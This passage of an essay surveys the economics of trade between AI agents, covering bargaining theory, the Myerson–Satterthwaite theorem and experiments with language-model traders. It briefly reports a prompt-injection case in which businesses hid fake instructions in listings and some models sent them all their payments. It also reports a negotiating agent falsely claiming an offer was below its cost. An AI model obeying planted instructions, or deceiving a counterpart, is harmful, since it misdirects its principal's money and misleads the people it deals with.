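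Negotiation should also take less human time. An agent can bargain with many landlords at once and start more than a year before its client needs a flat. Computing power then becomes the scarce resource. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if more computing power makes an agent perform better, the price of using it could rise with the stakes. If better performance means winning a larger share of a fixed gain, both sides may pay for more computing power and use up part of that gain. Faster negotiation doesn't give an agent a reason to reveal the lowest offer it would accept, a problem the next section discusses.

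Software may help more by making group deals practical. Procedures such as top trading cycles need complete rankings, which people find tedious to provide. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to work out these rankings from their clients' descriptions and behaviour, which would let markets use matching procedures that have so far been too demanding for people. This could break Ada, Ben and Cleo's deadlock, since each of them owns a single good. When agents own several goods each, finding an improvement is NP-complete, and easier communication does not change that. *On the computational complexity of the maximum trade problem* shows that arranging the largest possible number of trades is also NP-complete in a system where a computer compares traders' offers without prices. Computers can still solve many small problems of this kind.

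Enforcement is harder to automate, because an agent can check whether a parcel arrived, but somebody still has to decide who is liable if it didn't. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article about Project Deal, argues that the law is not ready for markets in which AI agents represent both parties.

Trust can sometimes make up for the absence of money. *Barter Relationships* (Prendergast and Stole, 2000) models barterers who keep their promises because a cheated partner would stop trading with them, which works only if they trade often enough. Software agents may trade very often, which should help, but a cheat who can return under a new name has little to fear from losing a partner. Shahidi and colleagues expect fake identities to become a serious problem because they are easy to create, and discuss remedies such as digital IDs and iris scans. They expect agents to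 make checking identities cheaper, but these remedies would need mass adoption to work well.

Whoever controls the marketplace sets its fees and limits on access, and could increase them. Shahidi and colleagues report that Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, now lets site owners charge AI agents for visits. Other platforms use lawsuits and terms of service to try to keep outside agents out. A platform may offer its own agent instead, which might ignore better offers elsewhere or steer clients towards what the platform wants to sell. If Ada's agent can use only one platform and Cleo's only another, Ada and Cleo are in the same position as the owners of the 9 and 11 o'clock slots, and making bargaining easier will not connect them.

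## What happens when agents do not know each other's preferences?

If only one trade is possible, Ada and Ben can reach an efficient allocation without knowing each other's preferences. Suppose Ada has a camera, Ben has a lens, and each can use only one of the two. A program asks each of them privately whether they want to swap, and swaps the items if both say yes. Ada's answer matters only if Ben says yes, and then she is choosing between the lens and the camera. She therefore does best by answering honestly, whatever Ben says. The same is true of Ben, so the rule is strategy-proof, like top trading cycles. It is also efficient, because the swap fails only if at least one of them would lose by it.

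### Holding out

Honesty may no longer be the best strategy once a second trade is possible. Suppose Ben also has a tripod, and both agents now prefer more goods to fewer. Ada would not give up the camera for the tripod alone, but two other trades would benefit both agents.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | camera for lens and tripod | camera for lens | no trade |
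| Ben | camera for lens | camera for lens and tripod | no trade |

Either trade leads to an efficient allocation. But Ada can claim that she would never give up the camera for the lens alone, and if Ben believes her, he will add the tripod. Ben can claim that he would never give up two things for one. If both hold out, they don't trade, and the allocation stays inefficient.

This temptation remains under any rule that always reaches an efficient allocation and never leaves anybody worse off than at the start, so no such rule is strategy-proof, even for two agents and three goods. If both agents report their true rankings, the rule must choose one of the two trades. If it chooses the camera for the lens, Ada could instead report that she prefers the camera to the lens alone. The rule could then no longer choose that trade, and leaving everything in place would be inefficient, so it would have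 to give her the tripod as well. If the rule chooses the larger trade, Ben can gain by a similar lie.

Whether Ada should hold out depends on how likely Ben is to give in and how much she would mind losing the trade. Her ranking does not determine whether she should, just as Ben's ranking did not determine whether he should accept a temporary loss in the three-agent deadlock.

Some procedures prevent a breakdown by forcing a result. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) studies two agents who take turns proposing one of several outcomes. Neither may propose an outcome that has already been proposed, and if they reject every proposal, the last remaining outcome stands. With five outcomes, each agent can reject two proposals, so each can avoid its two worst outcomes without knowing the other's ranking. If both know each other's rankings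 and plan ahead, they reach an efficient outcome.

If neither agent knows the other's ranking, no pair of strategies is a best reply for both agents under every possible ranking. An agent that knows the other's ranking can use it to get a better result. Erlich and colleagues also assume that both agents prefer any agreement to none, but traders can usually walk away with what they own, which is why Ada's refusal is believable.

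### Bargaining over a price

Money gives the agents many more trades to choose from, because every price is a different trade. Suppose Ada has a postcard that Ben might buy, and it is worth between \$0 and \$1 to each of them. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere in this range.

A program could fix a price of 50 cents and ask both whether they want to trade. This works like the single swap, so both answer honestly. But it misses some good trades. If the postcard is worth 10 cents to Ada and 40 cents to Ben, he refuses to pay 50. On average, the fixed price achieves gains of 12.5 cents, three quarters of the roughly 16.7 cents that trading whenever Ben's value is higher would achieve. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* shows that rules of this kind are the best available if honesty must be each agent's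 best choice whatever the other's value is. For traders who care only about their average gain, these rules amount to a fixed price or a random choice among fixed prices.

Ada and Ben can do better by naming prices themselves. Suppose both write down a price at the same time. If Ben's is at least as high as Ada's, they trade halfway between the two. If Ada asks for a cent more, she gets half a cent more whenever they still trade, but she loses the trade if Ben's price was only just high enough. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found strategies that balance these effects. If the postcard is worth $s$ to Ada and $b$ to Ben, in dollars, then

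$$\text{Ada asks } \tfrac{2}{3}s+\tfrac14, \qquad \text{Ben offers } \tfrac{2}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{12}.$$

Neither can gain by using a different strategy while the other uses this one. If the postcard is worth 30 cents to Ada and 60 to Ben, she asks for 45 cents, he offers about 48, and they trade. If it is worth only 45 cents to Ben, he offers about 38 and they don't trade, although both would gain from trading at 40 cents. In general, they trade only if the postcard is worth at least 25 cents more to Ben than to Ada.

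### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better bargaining procedure would not fix this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no procedure leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They make the following assumptions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each knows their own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a known range, in which every value is possible.
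- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both have quasi-linear utility and care only about their average gain.
- Each may refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- Nobody outside the trade adds money.

The proof covers every possible procedure, however many rounds of offers it has. For any procedure, a program could collect both agents' values and play each agent's best strategy for them. Neither agent has a reason to lie, since a lie would only make the program play a worse strategy for that agent. The proof therefore only needs to consider programs that give both agents a reason to be honest.

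Such a program has to reward agents for revealing their values. Suppose Ben values the postcard at 61 cents. If he reported 60 cents, he would have the same chance of getting it and the same average payment as a buyer who really values it at 60, but he would gain an extra cent whenever he got it. So for Ben to report honestly, his expected gain from doing so must exceed that buyer's by at least one cent times that buyer's probability of trade.

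If the agents trade whenever Ben's value is higher than Ada's, Ben trades with probability $b$ when his value is $b$ dollars. Integrating this probability from 0 to $b$ shows that his expected gain must be at least $b^2/2$ dollars, which averages about 16.7 cents over all his possible values. Ada needs the same average gain, by the same reasoning. Together they need about 33.3 cents on average, but trade creates only about 16.7, so an outsider would have to pay the difference.

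Now suppose the agents trade only if Ben's value exceeds Ada's by at least $k$. They trade less often, so the program needs to reward them less. Average gains from trade are $(1-k)^2(1+2k)/6$, and the two agents need $(1-k)^3/3$. The rule pays for itself if

$$\frac{(1-k)^2(1+2k)}{6}\;\ge\;\frac{(1-k)^3}{3}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad k\ge\tfrac14.$$

The best margin is therefore 25 cents, which is what the two strategies above produce. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no rule of any other form does better in this example. The average gain is then 9/64 of a dollar (about 14.1 cents), or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The agents trade in only 28% of meetings, though Ben's value is higher in 50%, but the trades they miss are worth less than 25 cents each.

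A broker can make things worse. If Ada and Ben can trade only through a broker who maximises his profit, he arranges trades only when their values differ by at least 50 cents. These trades achieve only half of the possible gains, even counting his profit. This is relevant to platforms that control how agents reach each other.

The assumption that every value in the range is possible also matters. Suppose an object is worth either \$1 or \$4 to the seller and either \$0 or \$3 to the buyer. A fixed price of \$2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, no procedure is fully efficient.

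*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the question to two assets. If each agent owns one, an efficient procedure can exist when the assets are complements, such as a camera and a lens, because each agent may gain more by completing the pair than the other loses by giving up its part. No efficient procedure exists in this case when the assets are substitutes, such as two cameras of different makes. If one agent owns both assets, an efficient procedure can exist for substitutes but not for complements.

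These results, which concern agents with dollar values, show that private information limits the Coase theorem even when sending an offer is free and instant. Agents with only rankings cannot work out how far to raise an asking price, but they too can have a reason to misrepresent what they would accept, as the tripod example shows.

### When is efficient trade possible after all?

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) shows that the impossibility depends on quasi-linear utility, under which an agent's wealth does not affect how much it will pay for the good. In the paper's example, an agent with $m$ dollars has utility $m$ without the good and $(1+\theta)m$ with it, where $\theta$ is a private number between 0 and 1. The good makes money more enjoyable, so a rich agent will pay more for it than a poor one with the same $\theta$.

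Suppose Ada has the good and \$20, and Ben has \$80. They put everything into a pot and hold a lottery for all of it. Ada wins with probability 20% and Ben with probability 80%, in proportion to the money they put in. If Ada's private number is $c$ and Ben's is $v$, their expected utilities are

$$0.2\times(1+c)\times100=20(1+c), \qquad 0.8\times(1+v)\times100=80(1+v).$$

Ada started with $20(1+c)$, so she is no worse off. Ben started with 80, so he gains. The agents cannot lie about their preferences because they don't have to report anything.

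The lottery is efficient because the good and the money are worth more together. Suppose instead that Ada had the good and \$70 while Ben had \$30. A lottery that gave Ada everything with probability 70%, and Ben everything otherwise, would leave her expected utility unchanged and raise his.

The general result does not require agents to stake all their money in this way, which few people would want to do. Garratt and Pycia prove that an efficient rule exists for almost any starting amounts of money under three main conditions: the agents dislike risk, they would pay more for the good if they were richer, and their private information does not change their utility much. The last condition can fail when the good's value is very uncertain. In a later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2023) find that efficient trade is also possible if risk aversion or the effects of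 wealth are large enough. With realistic assumptions about both, two parties can trade efficiently even if they know little about each other's values.

This weakens the theorem as an argument that private bargaining must fail, but it does not show that agents who simply haggle will reach an efficient result. The rules generally use lotteries, and their designer has to know how the agents' utility depends on money, which takes much more information than a ranking of bundles provides.

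### Learning from yes and no

An agent can also learn about its partner's preferences while trading, even if the partner only accepts or rejects offers. Consider two agents who trade divisible goods in small amounts. What matters for a small trade is how much each agent values a little more of each good. Let $a_i$ be this value for Ada and good $i$, let $b_i$ be Ben's, and let $T_i$ be the amount of good $i$ that Ada would receive, which is negative if she gives it up. Then

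$$\text{Ada gains if } \sum_i a_iT_i>0, \qquad \text{Ben gains if } \sum_i b_iT_i<0.$$

Multiplying all of Ben's values by ten would not change his answers, so Ada needs to learn only their ratios, which are his exchange rates. These depend only on his ranking of bundles. If Ben refuses a trade, he probably values what he would give up at least as much as what he would receive, which rules out some exchange rates.

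With two goods, an agent can look for an acceptable trade by making offers, because each answer narrows the range of rates the other agent might accept. Suppose a kilo of rice is worth 1.6 kilos of beans to Ada and 1.2 to Ben, but Ada doesn't know Ben's rate.

1. Ada offers 1 kilo of beans per kilo of rice. Ben refuses, so rice must be worth more than that to him.
2. The rates above 1 correspond to a range of directions on a graph of the two values. Ada tries the middle direction, which is 2.41 kilos of beans per kilo of rice. At that rate she would rather sell rice, so she offers to. Ben refuses, so his rate is below 2.41.
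3. The middle direction of what remains is about 1.50. At that rate Ada would rather buy rice. Ben accepts, and both gain.

With more goods, there are many exchange rates to learn at once. One published algorithm represents the possible directions of Ben's values as a cone and narrows it as he refuses offers:

1. Ada repeats the last trade that Ben accepted, since a small trade that helped both of them will often help again.
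2. If he refuses, she tests each good separately. She asks for a little of it if she would like more, or offers some if she would like less. If he refuses all of these, she knows whether he wants more or less of each good.
3. She draws a wide cone around the directions that are still possible and makes offers at right angles to its central line and to each other. She chooses the side of each trade that benefits her. Each refusal cuts off part of the cone.
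4. With $n$ goods, after $n-1$ refusals, she encloses what remains in a narrower cone and repeats the third step. If $\theta$ is the angle between the central line and the edge of the cone, the new angle $\theta'$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta'=\sin\theta\,\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{2n}}.$$

5. When Ben accepts, she makes the trade and starts again. She stops if she runs out of offers or the cone becomes narrow enough.

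The cone shrinks slowly. With three goods, it takes three refusals to test the goods separately, then 40 more to narrow the cone from 90° to below 10°. This leaves room for mistakes, since Ben may refuse an offer in the right direction if the amount is too large. Smaller offers lead to fewer mistakes but also smaller gains.

The algorithm guarantees that, if Ben's utility changes smoothly, then after a finite number of refusals in a row, his exchange rates are close to Ada's, or he is nearly as well off as any trade could make him, or both. If both agents' utilities also have diminishing returns, no trade could then give both of them more than a small gain. If Ben keeps accepting offers, the allocation approaches one that no trade could improve for both agents, provided that the trades shrink at a suitable rate and some further conditions hold.

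A mediator can use the same kind of information. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) describes one that asks each agent only which direction it would most like to move in, not how much it would gain. Under suitable conditions, the process settles at a point where no small change would help everybody.

All of this works less well if Ben plans ahead. In the rice example, he could refuse the offer of 1.50 kilos of beans. Ada would conclude that his rate was higher. After he refused two offers to sell him rice, at about 1.87 and 1.67, she would offer to buy his rice for about 1.58. By refusing one good offer, he would get almost the whole gain. But if Ada could make only three offers, his refusal would prevent the trade.

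The method also does not carry over easily to indivisible goods. A camera cannot be cut into small pieces, and Ben's refusal to give a lens for a book reveals little about whether he would give it for a book and a drum.

### Should agents see each other's values?

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models benefit from knowing their partner's preferences. It ran the same trading games with ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main game, two copies of one model, A and B, each held units of two resources and had a fixed value for every unit. A had between two and six units of the first resource and one of the second, while B had one of the first and between two and six of the second. Each placed a higher value on the resource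 that the other had more of.

The researchers told both agents to maximise their own gains. The agents could exchange up to eight messages in total, make at most three proposals each, and complete only one trade. Each model played 90 markets under each of three conditions: agents knew nothing about the other's values, knew which resource the other valued more, or knew the other's exact values. In all three, they knew what the other held.

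The score was the total gain from trade as a percentage of the highest possible total, or zero if the agents did not trade. Moving from rankings to exact values raised the score for some models and lowered it for others.

| Model | Knows the other's ranking | Knows the other's exact values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
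| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Exact values also lowered total gains for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and raised them for Grok 4.3.

In one of the markets, knowing more can reduce the total gain. A has three units of X, which it values at 5 each, and one of Y, which it values at 95. B has one unit of X, which it values at 55, and three of Y, which it values at 45 each. If they exchange three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300, the highest possible. If B gives only one Y for the three X, B gains 120 and A gains 80, for a total of 200.

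B would prefer the smaller total. If B knows only that A prefers Y, it cannot tell whether A would accept three X for one Y, but if it knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still gain 80.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer *extractive* if it gives the proposer more than the previous offer but reduces the total gain. In the 30 markets where B had the greater opportunity to make such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's agents made an average of 0.63 per negotiation when they knew rankings and 1.50 when they knew exact values. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain, and A's fell by 22.5. Claude Opus 5.5's average number of extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.13.

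Extractive counteroffers do not always lower total gains. GPT-6 Luna's agents also made more of them when they knew exact values, yet their total gains rose. Knowing exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 propose better trades in the first place, and both A and B gained in all three groups of markets.

An allocation can have a lower total and still be efficient. After B gives one Y for three X in the example, A has only Y left. It wants more Y but has no X to offer, so no further trade could help one agent without hurting the other. Exact values can therefore lead the agents to a different efficient allocation that is worse for A and has a lower total. They can also lead the agents to miss gains altogether. Erdogan and colleagues measure total gains, which require cardinal utility, and do not separate the two effects.

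The design of the game also favoured rankings. In all 90 markets, the total is highest if each agent trades away everything it has plenty of, one unit for one unit. Each agent can tell from the rankings alone that such an exchange helps both. With more kinds of resource, the best trade is harder to find.

In 12 markets with ten resources, having each agent hand over everything it had plenty of achieved only 43–72% of the maximum. When agents knew exact values instead of rankings, the best proposal improved for all ten models, and the final total improved for nine of them and barely changed for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. These gains came even though B had the greater opportunity to extract value in all 12 markets, so the benefit of finding better trades outweighed a strong incentive to demand too much.

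Agents can partly make up for not knowing each other's preferences by talking more. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points when its agents started with no information, but by only 2.8 points when they knew exact values. This test used only six markets.

The models also bargained over the price of a single item, where any agreement is efficient because the total gain is fixed. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agents agreed in 80% of cases when they knew only that some price would suit both, and in every case when they knew exact values. But the split became very uneven, and a seller who spoke first took 98.7% of the gain on average.

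Some negotiations between agents that did not know each other's preferences failed as the theory would predict. In one, the item cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller \$22.40 and was worth \$26.60 to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The buyer offered \$25, the seller falsely replied that this was below its cost, and they never agreed. The agents believed that cost and value could each be anywhere from \$20 to \$100, and for that range the best possible rule allows a trade only if the gap is at least \$20. The gap here was \$4.20, so perfectly rational bargainers would often miss such a trade too.

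Knowing exact values instead of rankings reduced gains most in auctions where three buyers and three sellers submitted prices once, at the same time. Nine of the ten models did worse, with Claude Opus 5.5's total gains falling from 94.6% to 64.1% and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. A seller that knows an item is worth \$80 to a buyer may ask for \$75, while the buyer, knowing that it costs the seller \$30, may offer \$35. Agents that negotiate in turn can revise such prices, but these agents could not.

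Erdogan and colleagues gave their agents fixed numerical values, but acknowledge that real agents may have uncertain preferences and changing goals. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary when it plays the same market again. They asked every model for low reasoning effort. The rankings covered single resources, and each agent valued a bundle as the sum of its parts, so the results may not apply to agents who rank whole bundles. In the two-resource markets, each agent always had what the other wanted, so the experiment did not test how agents cope without a double coincidence of wants.

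The effect of exact values also depends on who receives them. In 30 of the two-resource markets, the researchers told a third copy of the model to maximise the total gain by proposing a trade, which the two agents could only accept or reject. With exact values, all four models tested came close to the highest possible total as mediators, while direct negotiation between the agents worked better with rankings than with exact values. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A mediator that had to ask the agents for their values would face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, because each agent could gain by misreporting.

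## How well do today's AI agents trade?

Researchers who let AI agents trade usually report what share of the possible gains the agents achieved. A low share does not necessarily mean that the agents traded badly. Ada, Ben and Cleo, for example, made no mistakes and still got stuck with the camera, the lens and the book. To interpret a low share, one has to know what competent traders would have achieved under the same rules. Few experiments include this comparison, but one can work it out for several of the others.

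### When pairs have little or nothing to trade

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, describe a simulated world in which six agents never traded. Each agent needed energy to keep going. The agents could send messages, elect a leader who chose supplies for the group, and transfer energy to each other. They posted 76 public messages but transferred no energy, although all six still had some when they used up their quota of model calls.

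Every agent in Zhang and Shang's study held the same good and wanted more of it, so any transfer would have hurt the giver. Exchange theory therefore suggests that the agents didn't trade because the allocation was already efficient. This explanation is simpler than Zhang and Shang's conclusion that agents need productive work before they start exchanging things.

In 12 other worlds, the agents could earn energy by solving computer-security puzzles. They earned 944 units and made 86 transfers worth about 135 units in total, though two of the worlds had no transfers. Many of the transfers were rescues, since 34 went to agents that had too little energy for their next daily charge. But 18 were loans that the borrower repaid within a day, which are trades of energy now for energy later. In the six worlds where an elected leader assigned the puzzles, agents also traded a vote for a puzzle three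 times. These results suggest that agents trade once they have different things to offer, but only one world lacked production, and Zhang and Shang identify the models only as GPT and DeepSeek.

Imas and Krishnan tested a market where trade could help everybody, but two agents rarely wanted each other's goods. Each of $n$ agents started with a different good, wanted one of the others, and could take one action per round. Small groups succeeded, but groups of 8 to 12 agents succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts.

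Agents who traded only for the good they wanted would probably have done even worse. When Imas and Krishnan later gave the agents an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted, so exactly one agent must have wanted each good. If the wants were otherwise random, then in a group of $n$ agents, the owner of the good an agent wants would want that agent's good in return about one time in $n$. Direct swaps could then get only about one agent in eight its good in a group of eight, and one in twelve in a group of twelve.

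Agents would all have done better by accepting any swap that gives their partner the good it wants, unless they had to give up their own favourite. An agent that cares about only one good loses nothing by exchanging one good it doesn't want for another. Under this rule, each swap satisfies at least one more agent, and the last swap in a circle satisfies two, so eight agents in a circle need only seven swaps. Agents that failed must have refused harmless swaps, failed to find each other or run out of rounds. The reported success rates do not separate these causes.

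A central planner improved the results only slightly, and theorems about pairwise trade don't explain why. When exactly one agent wants each good, the top trading cycles algorithm gives every agent what it wants in a single round. A short program could have done the planner's job, so the shortfall came from the agents or from how they communicated.

Imas and Krishnan also let the agents issue IOUs. A few trades followed, but the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the models identified this in conversation as the sensible solution. According to a reply on Krishnan's blog, the agents didn't use money unless explicitly told to.

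On the exchange, agents could post bids and offers, and every agent succeeded. The number of messages grew in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages. This agrees with Ostroy and Starr's theorem that money removes the need for a planner. But the exchange introduced both money and a central place to trade, and a trader with a stock of every good, like Dana in the market for rice, beans and lentils, might have done as well without money. Prices also stayed fixed in the run with eight agents, so it did not test whether agents can find the right prices. Imas and Krishnan describe the models only as state of the art and do not say how many runs they made, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are.

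### The same agents under different rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the agents' values fixed and changed only the trading rules. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period and knew only its own value or cost and what had happened in earlier periods. The highest possible gain was 120, from three trades. Each model played ten markets of five periods under every set of rules.

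Three of the five sets of rules work as follows. In a call market, agents submit sealed prices, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept a standing offer or post one. In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each names one price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The table gives the gains as a percentage of the maximum.

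| | Call market | Double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 | 81.0 |
| Average | 88.6 | 71.5 | 56.4 |

Agents who named their true values would always gain the maximum of 120 in the call market. In bilateral bargaining they would gain less, because the program may pair the buyer who values the item at 100 with the seller whose cost is 85. Averaged over all possible pairings, they would gain 101.25, or about 84% of the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 81%, nearly everything the pairings allowed, so most of its loss came from the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than half of what its pairings allowed.

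Some of this caution is rational. If agents thought every value from 0 to 100 equally likely and used the best bargaining strategies from the previous section, they would trade only when their values differed by at least 25, and their gains would average about 74% of the maximum. The four models lost 44 percentage points on average. By this estimate, about 16 of those points came from random pairing, 10 from caution that is rational when values are private, and 18 from the agents themselves. The last two figures are rough because the agents did not know the range of values.

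Private information reduces the gains from trade much less when several buyers and sellers trade in one place. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a strategy-proof rule that McAfee published in 1992. A program finds the efficient number of trades and, where possible, sets the price at the average of the bids from the buyer and seller who just miss out. If that price does not suit everyone who would trade, the program drops the least valuable trade. In Chupilkin's market, the two bids are 50 and 85, so the price is 67.50. All three efficient trades benefit both sides at that price, so honest agents would gain the full 120.

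*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with central procedures in markets that match each participant with one partner, such as workers with jobs. Agents either negotiated freely or reported their preferences to a central procedure. The central procedures generally produced more efficient and more stable matches, meaning for stability that fewer pairs preferred each other to their assigned partners.

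The agents also reported their preferences more honestly than people do. This was true under *deferred acceptance*, in which one side applies in order of preference and the other side keeps its best applicant so far, and under a more efficient variant. The variant is not strategy-proof, meaning that agents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but it did not always lead to more honest reports than the variant. Designers therefore cannot assume that agents will be most honest under strategy-proof mechanisms.

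### Refusing to close a deal

The double auction is a harder test, because anyone can accept a good offer at any time. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had private price limits between \$0.75 and \$3.25. Six pairs could trade at the market-clearing price of \$2, although the sixth trade would produce no gain. Each of the five rounds had up to 300 turns, and a program picked an agent at random for each turn. That agent could improve on the best standing bid or ask, or accept the other side's best offer.

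The table shows averages over ten runs for each model. The price spread is the standard deviation of prices around \$2, as a percentage of \$2.

| | Trades per round | Share of gains, round 1 | Share of gains, round 5 | Price spread, round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
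| People (Smith) | 5–7 | – | – | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4's agents usually improved an offer by one cent and accepted only when the best bid and ask had almost met. If the bid and ask start \$1 apart, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 100 offers, so a round has time for only about three such trades. Gemini's agents accepted when the gap was about 50 cents on average. Before accepting, they used more words about urgency and certainty in their reasoning, such as "waiting" and "secure", and fewer about strategy.

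GPT-5.4's agents also bargained poorly when they moved second. They almost always opened by naming their own price limit, which left them no profit and revealed their private value.

Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have led to more trades, but good trades were already available. A buyer can gain immediately by accepting an ask below its limit. Waiting for a better price can be sensible, but GPT-5.4's agents waited so long that their markets lost between a third and two thirds of the possible gains in every round.

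According to Aldridge, Smith's human traders reached nearly full efficiency almost immediately. In 1993, Gode and Sunder showed that programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, come close to human efficiency. Their market was different, though, and a limit of 300 turns might hinder random bidders too. Running their programs in Struski and colleagues' market would show how much of the lost efficiency comes from that market's rules.

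GPT-5 did much better in Chupilkin's double auction, where each agent had only one turn per period and so could not keep waiting. This suggests that the chance to hold out causes much of the delay, but the models and values also differed.

### Being too agreeable

Agents can also lose gains from trade by agreeing too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a trading game with 216 people and then had AI agents play from the same starting positions. Each group of three had only people or only one kind of agent. Every player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everybody, and each other colour was worth between 10 cents and \$1, depending on the player. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine offers per game.

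Qian and colleagues measured the players' total gain as a share of the highest total possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. In the game with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% on average and GPT-4o 62%. Over the games with two, three and four colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%. A program that worked out which values the other players might have from the offers they accepted and rejected did best, with 74–80%.

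Green chips have the same role here as salt did for Ada, Ben and Cleo, so the restriction to trading in pairs was probably not the main obstacle. The program also had the same information and number of turns as GPT-4o, so at least 12 of the 38 percentage points that GPT-4o lost in the three-colour game must have come from how it traded.

GPT-4o and Gemini often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. Other language-model agents usually accepted these offers. Because GPT-4o and Gemini gave up chips early, they often lacked what they needed for a better trade later.

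In one game, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents accepted nine blue for nine red, gaining \$1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained \$2, but the player had only one red chip left. The researchers call this "forced regret". It is not necessarily a mistake, because the player could not have known that a better offer was coming. "Unforced regret" is closer to a missed trade. For example, another player in the same game refused two green chips for three blue ones, which would have gained 10 cents, and never got a better chance.

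GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which could not reliably propose valid trades. GPT-6 Sol, a later model, did much better in a simpler game tested by Erdogan and colleagues.

### Finding the right seller

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents had to find a partner before they could trade. The agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A typical customer wanted one to three particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music, and a purchase was worth nothing unless it included all of them. Each customer did best by buying from the cheapest business that met every requirement. Customers did not depend on each other's purchases, so a deadlock like Ada, Ben and Cleo's could not occur.

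Bansal and colleagues separated finding businesses from choosing between them. When each customer's agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible customer welfare. When agents had to write their own search queries and look through pages of ten results, every model did worse. Most of the larger models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right dishes and ignores amenities.

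When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which used minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases.

The agents also favoured whichever business replied first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never the third. As a result, they can miss cheaper offers that arrive later, and businesses have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

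Some agents bought from businesses that manipulated them. When a business hid fake instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every kind of manipulation tested.

### Trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of \$100. Claude agents then bargained for them on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

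The employees had listed more than 500 items, so most went unsold. The number of unsold items doesn't measure the market's efficiency, because many may have had no buyer who valued them more than their owner did. The interviews could help to identify missed trades. For example, the agents missed one if a seller would have accepted \$10 for an unsold item and somebody else had said they would pay \$20.

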